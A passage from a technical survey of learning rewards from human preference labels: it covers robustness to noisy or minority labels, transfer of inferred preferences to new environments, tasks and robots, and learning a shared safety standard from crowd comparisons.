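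Individual scores varied widely. Rajaram and colleagues emphasise that one baseline, DPPO, lost 73 per cent of its score on one dataset, falling from 108 to 29, when a fifth of the labels were flipped. But it scored 55 with 40 per cent flipped, so part of the fall was probably chance. They also report that SARA's overall advantage is statistically significant, with p-values below 0.01, but the test treats 24 results as independent when they come from only six datasets at four flip rates each.

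The choice of dataset also affects how well scores reflect the quality of the learned reward. On a walking dataset with many expert trajectories, all four methods scored about 109 with up to 20 per cent of labels flipped. On a similar hopping dataset without added flips, Preference Transformer scored 90, compared with 81 for a policy trained on the true reward, although its learned reward was almost unrelated to the true one (a correlation of −0.09). *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that offline algorithms can do well on such data with a wrong reward. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence for SARA than some of the scores. On the walking dataset with 40 per cent of labels flipped, SARA's reward still had a correlation of 0.51 with the true one, while Preference Transformer's had fallen to −0.14.

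In another test, Rajaram and colleagues replaced the summaries of sets of trajectories with a separate code for each trajectory, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these codes. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the score fell from 84 to 65 on one hopping dataset and from 78 to 66 on one walking dataset. The change made little difference on the two datasets with many expert trajectories. The test altered both the summaries and the reward model, so it can't show which of them makes SARA robust.

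Separating the pairs also discards information. If an annotator correctly prefers a poor trajectory to a terrible one, SARA treats the poor one as an example to follow. Rajaram and colleagues don't recommend SARA for every case. They note that ordinary reward models work well when labels are good and the data contain many expert trajectories.

### Several reward experts

*PrefMoE*, which weights several reward experts for each trajectory, assumes that conflicting labels reflect different standards of judgement. With four experts and weights g₁(σ) to g₄(σ) that sum to 1, the reward for step t of a trajectory σ is

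r(t) = g₁(σ)r₁(t) + g₂(σ)r₂(t) + g₃(σ)r₃(t) + g₄(σ)r₄(t).

One expert might specialise in smoothness and another in speed, though nobody assigns these roles.

*PrefMoE* reports the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, although no method won on every task. The walking-robot and maze tasks used crowd labels, and the robot-arm tasks used a separate set of human labels. With a single expert, the model is identical to the earlier PrefMMT, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of having several experts. The comparison with RIME is less clear because the offline version of RIME scores each step separately, while PrefMoE uses the whole segment. A difference between them could come from that rather than from how they treat noise.

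To test robustness, the researchers flipped 10 to 30 per cent of the crowd labels. The resulting error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many labels were already wrong. If 20 per cent were wrong, flipping 30 per cent of all labels at random would raise the error rate to 38 per cent, since some flips correct existing errors.

### Checking labels against similar examples

Pan and colleagues, whose estimates of noise in language datasets appeared earlier, also propose a method for training on such data. It scores individually labelled responses and assumes that similar responses should have similar labels.

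The method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. It matches each labelled response to a response as scored by the current reward model. The cost is

squared distance between the two texts' embeddings + difference between label and score.

Suppose the data contain ten very similar answers, nine labelled good and one labelled bad, and the model scores all ten highly. The answer labelled bad has no close match, because a match would need both similar text and a low score. SelectiveRM only has to match a fraction κ of the data, so it can leave this answer out.

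Pan and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of remedies by flipping labels in three datasets and training many methods on the same noisy data. The table shows each method's squared error on unaltered test labels. In Co-teaching, which TREND extends, two networks choose low-loss examples for each other. ILDE, which estimates label errors separately for each example, had the lowest error of the older methods on all three datasets.

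| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

In this comparison, loss correction and co-teaching helped only a little, and almost equally. Methods that allow the error rate to differ between examples did better. The comparison covers single responses, so its results may not apply to pairs of robot trajectories.

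The final policy improved less than the reward model did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM's error was 36 per cent lower than that of a reward model without protection against noisy labels. Two language models trained with SelectiveRM's rewards scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher on three safety tests judged by another language model.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails when errors follow a consistent pattern. If annotators wrongly mark all ten similar answers as bad, the labels agree and the method has no basis for excluding any of them. The best κ is also roughly the share of correct labels, so users again need an estimate of the error rate.

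### Labels that record strength

Graded labels make some mistakes less serious. If the method of Afsharrad and colleagues has learned thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 between grades, a lead of 2 makes the middle of three grades the most likely label, with a probability of about 35 per cent.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets that grade preferences on seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They compared the main version of their method with three simpler ways of using the grades, such as giving strong preferences more weight. On two benchmarks, their method beat the best of the three in 7 of 12 comparisons, but the average margin was close to zero. No single simpler method did as well overall.

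They then corrupted 25 to 100 per cent of the labels. Moving every label by one level hardly changed the scores, which ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. This makes sense because such a shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can never reverse a preference.

The method performed as well as before when random labels replaced a quarter of the originals, and it still learned something useful when they replaced half. These replacement rates are not comparable with flip rates, because a random label among seven levels reverses the preference only three times in seven. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses about 21 per cent of them.

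Afsharrad and colleagues also found that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in reward was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that their model's mistakes are less severe. However, its training penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep all the rewards small, so scale may explain part of the difference. The number of wrongly ranked pairs, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

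### When a minority looks like noise

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer the treasure hunter's long route to the middle one, and the other 20 prefer the middle one because they hate walking. An ordinary reward model learns that the long route wins with probability 0.8. The loss is 0.22 for each majority label and 1.61 for each minority label, so a filter that keeps the 60 per cent of labels with the lowest loss discards the whole minority. The model then trains on unanimous labels and becomes more confident. If its probability for the long route rises above 0.999, the offline version of RIME changes the 20 minority labels to favour the long route.

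Other remedies can have the same effect. Loss correction with an assumed flip rate of 20 per cent turns the 80–20 split into certainty. SARA's summary describes what most preferred trajectories have in common. A plot by Rajaram and colleagues shows that some trajectories that annotators preferred but that earned little true reward lie far from this summary. They present this as evidence that the method resists mistakes, but trajectories preferred by a minority could lie just as far away.

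*PrefMoE* makes this criticism of filters, though its experts still produce a single reward for everyone. Rajaram and colleagues reply in part by limiting their claims to tasks with one criterion. They suggest that SARA could use more sets, such as "preferred and fast" and "preferred and slow", but haven't tested this. Someone would also have to decide which trajectories belong in each set.

If the dataset records who gave each label, developers can check whose labels a filter discards. The filter should discard about the same share of each annotator's labels if the annotators are equally careful and their mistakes are random. If it discards most of the labels from a few people, those people may be careless or may have different preferences, and asking them the same questions again can help show which.

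## Do inferred preferences hold in new settings?

An inferred preference is most useful where nobody has recorded the right behaviour yet. A setting can be new in four ways:

| What changes | Example | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The preference weights | A hunter with a weight of 0.5 arrives, and all the recorded hunters had 0.2 or 0.8 | The map and the objectives |
| The dynamics, meaning where each action leads | A bridge opens or a path collapses | What the hunter wants |
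| The task or the robot's body | Comparisons of treasure hunts have to guide a berry picker | Some standard that applies to both tasks |
| The people or their circumstances | Someone else takes over, or night falls and safety matters more | Whatever the old and new preferences share |

Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at another. A preference-conditioned policy may serve a new hunter perfectly but still try to cross a river where the bridge has been removed, because it learned its routes on the old map. A reward that remains accurate on a new map still describes only one hunter's preferences.

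The smallest change is to preference weights that were not in the demonstrations, and most of the tests described earlier concern this case. Pareto inverse reinforcement learning and Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning are designed for preferences that no demonstrator had, but in the same environment as the demonstrations. CoMI-IRL needed trajectories of each new behaviour first.

### When the environment changes

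Suppose the hunter stands at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a chest worth 8, the right door leads to an empty room, and the hunter always goes left. One reward function that explains this gives 8 for being in the chest room. Another gives 8 for going through the left door and nothing for the chest. If the two rooms are swapped, an agent with the first reward function goes right and finds the chest, while an agent with the second goes left into the empty room and still gets a reward of 8.

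The second reward is a shaped version of the first, with a potential of 8 in the chest room and 0 elsewhere. Shaping is harmless in every environment as long as the bonus depends on the room the agent reaches. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action has to attach the bonus to the left door, because that door led to the chest room on the old map.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to keep such facts out of the reward. Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a discriminator, but the discriminator has a fixed form:

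D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

D estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The function g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h accounts for the shaping. In the example without discounting, g is 8 in the chest room and 0 elsewhere, while h is 8 at the junction, 8 in the chest room and 0 in the empty room. f is therefore 0 for the left door and −8 for the right one, which explains why the hunter goes left. On the new map, a new agent trains only on g, not on h, whose values depend on where the doors lead.

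Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the method imitates an ideal demonstrator exactly and three conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state. A hunter who dislikes the act of climbing, wherever it leads, breaks this condition.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- A chain links any two states, and for each neighbouring pair in the chain some state can lead directly to both.

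The junction meets the last condition only if the hunter can also wait there, so that it leads to all three places. Otherwise, we could add 5 to g and h in both rooms and subtract 5 from g at the junction without changing f for any step. On a new map, an agent that can stay in the empty room would then collect 5 per step just for being there.

In simulated tests, an agent using a learned reward that depended only on the state could still get through a maze after the researchers moved a wall. With the same kind of reward, a four-legged robot learned to move with two legs disabled, though less well than with the true reward. Transfer failed in both tests when the learned reward could also depend on the action.

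Another remedy, from the identifiability theorems, is to observe the same preference in two environments. These theorems assume that each policy is known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the theorems' rank condition no longer guarantees transfer when we have only demonstrations. They replace this yes-or-no condition with the principal angles between the sets of rewards that remain possible in each environment, which measure how different the environments are.

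A two-dimensional example shows why the angle matters. Suppose each of two environments narrows the reward down to a line, and the true reward lies where the lines cross. If limited data shifts each line by up to δ in either direction, the crossing point can move by up to δ / sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the lines. This is 1.4δ at 90 degrees, 11δ at 10 degrees and 115δ at 1 degree.

The bridge on the hunter's map has a similar effect, moving the boundary between the middle and long routes from a weight of 0.67 to 0.5. A bridge that saved only one step would move it to 0.64, so we would learn almost nothing new from watching a hunter stay on the middle route.

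Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that transfers to any other dynamics. They also give a condition under which a reward learned from a single environment transfers to small changes in its dynamics. For example, a reward learned from one driver in one city may still work when there are a few roadworks, but the single-environment result doesn't guarantee that it will work in another city.

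### Borrowing labels from another task

In a new task, even the states may mean something different. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) transfers comparison labels from one robot task to another by matching trajectories. It looks for a matching that preserves the distances between trajectories within each task, so it never compares a source trajectory with a target trajectory directly.

Suppose three source clips A, B and C have distances of 1 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. Three clips from the new task have distances of 3 between X and Y, 1 between Y and Z, and 4 between X and Z. Matching A with Z, B with Y and C with X makes the distances agree exactly. If the annotator preferred C to A, the method labels X as better than Z.

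Real distances never agree perfectly, so the method uses soft matches. T_ij says how much of source clip i is matched to target clip j, and the method chooses these numbers to minimise

Σ (d(i, i′) − d(j, j′))² T_ij T_i′j′,

where d is the distance between two clips of the same task. Each pair in the new task then receives an average of the source labels, weighted by how well the pairs match, and the method rounds this average to a definite label.

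The distances contain no information about which end is good. If A, B and C were evenly spaced, and X, Y and Z were too, matching A with X would fit as well as matching A with Z, but one of the two matchings would reverse every transferred label. The method therefore relies on both tasks being uneven in the same way, for example with good clips resembling one another more than bad ones do.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. The labels for the first four tasks below came from two other tasks, pressing a button and closing a tap, and the figures are averages over the two. The labels for the last two came from a task called Square. The success-rate columns compare policies trained on labels computed from the new task's true reward with policies trained on transferred labels. All numbers are percentages.

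| New task | Transferred labels that were right | Success, in-task labels | Success, transferred labels | Success, transferred labels and robust reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 87 | 89 | 85 | 88 |
| Close a door | 75 | 95 | 66 | 82 |
| Open a drawer | 77 | 97 | 80 | 87 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 69 | 86 | 74 | 78 |
| Move a can | 70 | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| Lift an object | 63 | 69 | 62 | 74 |

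Across all ten combinations of source and target, the success rate fell from 84 per cent with in-task labels to 71 per cent with transferred ones. The robust reward model raised the latter to 78 per cent. This model predicts a normal distribution for each step's reward and trains on random samples from it as well as its mean, with a penalty that stops the distributions from becoming too narrow. The 13-point drop is a fairer measure of the effect of transfer than the remaining 6-point gap, because the policies with in-task labels used the ordinary reward model.

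About a quarter of the transferred labels were wrong. If the errors are random, four transferred labels are worth about one correct label under the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule. But mismatched clips probably cause systematic errors, since each one affects every comparison it appears in.

On the lifting task, 37 per cent of the transferred labels were wrong, yet the ordinary reward model's success rate fell only to 62 per cent, from 69 per cent with correct labels. With the robust model, the rate rose to 74 per cent. The results varied widely between runs, so this may be chance, but it could also mean that the recorded data favoured good behaviour regardless of the labels. The labels clearly mattered on the first four tasks, since a simpler transfer method based on direct similarity between trajectories led to a success rate of only 38 per cent.

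Rajaram and colleagues, whose method SARA rewards trajectories for resembling preferred ones, also used comparisons between a hopping robot's trajectories to label data from a walking robot. The two robots are similar in that both move in a plane and their benchmarks reward them for going forward without falling, so the same standard for judging behaviour can apply to both.

### A shared space of preferences

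Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrefO2O* that matching raw trajectories fails when tasks or robots differ too much. Their method first learns a common description of what people compare. A small network for each source task converts that task's states and actions into a common format, and a shared network condenses each clip into a list of numbers. Subtracting one clip's list from the other's gives the difference that the annotator judged.

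Another network compresses these differences into what the paper calls a latent preference space. It is trained so that each compressed difference can be used to reconstruct the original and predict the annotator's label, and so that the compressed differences have a similar average and spread in every source task. This similarity discourages the space from recording which task a pair came from. A reward model is trained on the same data.

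In the new task, the robot practises while the method matches its pairs of clips to the labelled source pairs, using distances as in PEARL. Each new pair takes the label with the most matched weight, and counts in training according to

confidence = share of the winning label × exp(−error / average source error),

where the error measures how badly the compression network reconstructs the pair. If 60 per cent of the matched weight favours the first clip and the error equals the source average, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22. If the error is twice the average, it falls to 0.08. The method draws 20 per cent of each batch from unfamiliar pairs at the start and only unfamiliar pairs by the end, so this weighting matters more as training goes on.

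Direction is a bigger problem here than in PEARL. The order of the clips in a pair is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses both the difference and the label. If the source pairs point equally often in each direction, a matching and its mirror image may fit the distances about equally well but give opposite labels. The published description includes no step for choosing between them, although the reported label accuracy suggests that the experiments usually produced the right one.

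Wang and colleagues collected 100 human labels for each source task, from students and staff who had some experience with robot manipulation. Most tests used two or three source tasks and no labels for the new one. The method did better than both PEARL and a vision-language model that labelled images. It also matched or exceeded a method that had labels for the new task, computed from the true reward. When the source and target robots had different bodies, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points.

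The comparison with in-task labels doesn't show that labels from another task are as good as direct ones, because PrefO2O starts the new task with a trained reward model and the method it is compared with starts from scratch. Without the trained reward model, PrefO2O learned more slowly at first but caught up on several tasks. Only one baseline received human labels for the new task, and it got 100. It was designed for about ten thousand source-task labels but had only 300, and it performed poorly throughout.

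On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL stacked the cubes in 2 attempts and moved the object in 1. Ten attempts per task are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the gap between the methods is large.

A preference for competent movement seems to carry over to new settings. Along the direction in the latent space that separates preferred from rejected clips, the robot's hand approached the object faster, took a straighter path and, to a lesser extent, moved more smoothly. Nearly everyone wants these qualities in a robot arm. In the treasure hunter example, the method could learn that wandering in circles is bad, but the tests don't show that it could carry over how a particular hunter weighs treasure against steps. The tests measured task success, and nobody asked the annotators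 whether they preferred the new behaviour.

### Priorities that shift with circumstances

A fixed set of preference weights becomes wrong when circumstances change. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as hidden quantities that change over time. Its method, Dynamic Preference Inference, keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it from recent experience and feeds the inferred weights to a preference-conditioned policy.

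Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the hunter's weight on treasure is 0.8, but allow a 1 per cent chance that it has dropped to 0.2. As calculated earlier, a somewhat erratic hunter takes the short route on 88 per cent of trips with the lower weight and 0.3 per cent with the higher one. After a single short trip, the probability of the lower weight is

0.01 × 0.88 / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.003) ≈ 75 per cent.

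An observer who assumes that weights never change would pool this trip with a hundred earlier ones and barely adjust the estimate. The opposite error is to expect change too readily and mistake every slip for a new preference.

Cao and colleagues tested their method on managing queues, crossing a maze and controlling simulated movement, with events that changed the objectives partway through. They report better performance after each change than with fixed weights or a simpler rule for adjusting them. The method infers the weights from the agent's own recent return vectors, which record what the agent achieved. These can show that safety has worsened and needs more attention, but they may not show that a person has changed their mind. The tests are therefore more about whether the method adapts to new circumstances than whether it adapts to new people.

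### A safety standard shared by a crowd

People with different goals may still agree on what to avoid. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn such a shared standard from comparison labels and apply it to tasks that none of the annotators had in mind. They assume that each annotator's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step.

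If the penalty K is more than twice the largest possible personal reward over a whole trajectory, every annotator prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. A single reward model trained on unlimited labels will then also rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones. The experiments don't meet this condition. In the running task, a step earns at most 1 and a segment has 64 steps, so K would have to exceed 128. Lin and Brown used 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the robots to explore. With K at 10, an annotator could prefer a fast segment with one unsafe step to a slow safe one.

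The obvious way to reuse such a reward model is to add it to the reward for the new task. Rajaram and colleagues name this as an advantage of their own learned rewards. The trouble is that the model also contains the annotators' personal goals. If one group supplies most of the labels, its goals can take over completely. Lin and Brown prove that this happens when the group's share exceeds

(n − 1) / (n + m),

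where n is the number of trajectories. To find m, take every pair on which the annotators disagree, count how many trajectories the dominant group ranks between the two, and keep the lowest count. With 100 trajectories and m = 50, a share of 66 per cent is enough. With m = 0, the theorem requires 99 per cent.

Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. An encoder infers a code for an annotator's goal from a set of 16 comparisons by that annotator, and a policy learns to behave well under each code. For a new task, a second policy chooses a code at every step to maximise the task's own reward, with no information about safety. If all the hunters in the data avoid the ravine, any mixture of their behaviours should avoid it too.

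The next table shows averages over six simulated tasks, both when every goal had the same number of labels and when one goal had ten times as many as each of the others. A reward of 1 equals that of a method that is given the safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals that of a policy that ignores safety. One version of the method learns its policies through a reward model, and the other learns them directly from the labels.

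| Method | Reward, balanced | Cost, balanced | Reward, imbalanced | Cost, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Combining behaviours, through a reward model | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Combining behaviours, directly from labels | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The first row averages the results of ten weightings of the two rewards, including very poor ones. With equal weighting and balanced labels, adding the rewards had a cost of only 0.05 and a reward of 0.82, and did better than combining behaviours on two of the six tasks. But this method requires someone to find a good weighting without being able to measure safety.

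In what the paper calls sparse annotation, the total number of labels stayed the same, but no two annotators judged the same pair. The average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03 for the version with a reward model and from 0.02 to 0.10 for the other. A fivefold increase is substantial for a safety measure, although Lin and Brown call these changes a slight degradation.

Separate experiments tested a real shortage of labels and the effect of flipping labels at random. In both cases safety got worse while the task reward hardly changed, so a developer who watches only the task reward will miss the problem. Smaller sets of comparisons per annotator also harmed safety. If a set contains only pairs of unsafe trajectories, the less dangerous one in each pair looks like something to imitate.

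The new goals were close to those in the training data:

| Task | Goals behind the labels | Goals in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a place, avoiding hazards | The four corners of the map | Places anywhere on the map |
| Run between two walls | Speeds of 0 and 5 | Speeds from 0 to 5 |
| Circle between two walls | Speeds of 0 and 6 | Speeds from 0 to 6 |
| Ant and Swimmer, with a speed limit | Four directions | Forty directions |
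| HalfCheetah, with a speed limit | Forwards and backwards | The same two |

A small language test went slightly further. Two simulated users ranked answers about birds, dogs and cats in opposite orders, but both rejected harmful answers. The new tasks used rankings that neither user held. Half the test pairs contained a harmful answer, and the method never chose it. The method earned a task reward of 0.75, which is about the best a safe policy could do, because the task rewarded the harmful answer in about a quarter of all pairs.

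If a safety standard allows some risk, combining behaviours that each meet it can produce one that doesn't. Suppose every hunter accepts at most one dangerous river crossing per trip. One hunter always crosses the first river, and another always crosses the second. A policy that switches between their habits may cross both, which neither hunter would accept. Lin and Brown suggest switching less often, which reduces this risk but leaves fewer ways to solve the new task.

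All the labels in these experiments came from programs that shared the same safety rule. The main experiments used 80,000 comparisons for each goal, which a person would need about 90 hours to label at four seconds each. Lin and Brown leave open whether real annotators agree on safety closely enough for the method to work. A mountaineer and a parent with a pushchair might label the same ravine path differently, and the encoder would then encode the mountaineer's tolerance for risk as one more behaviour to choose from.
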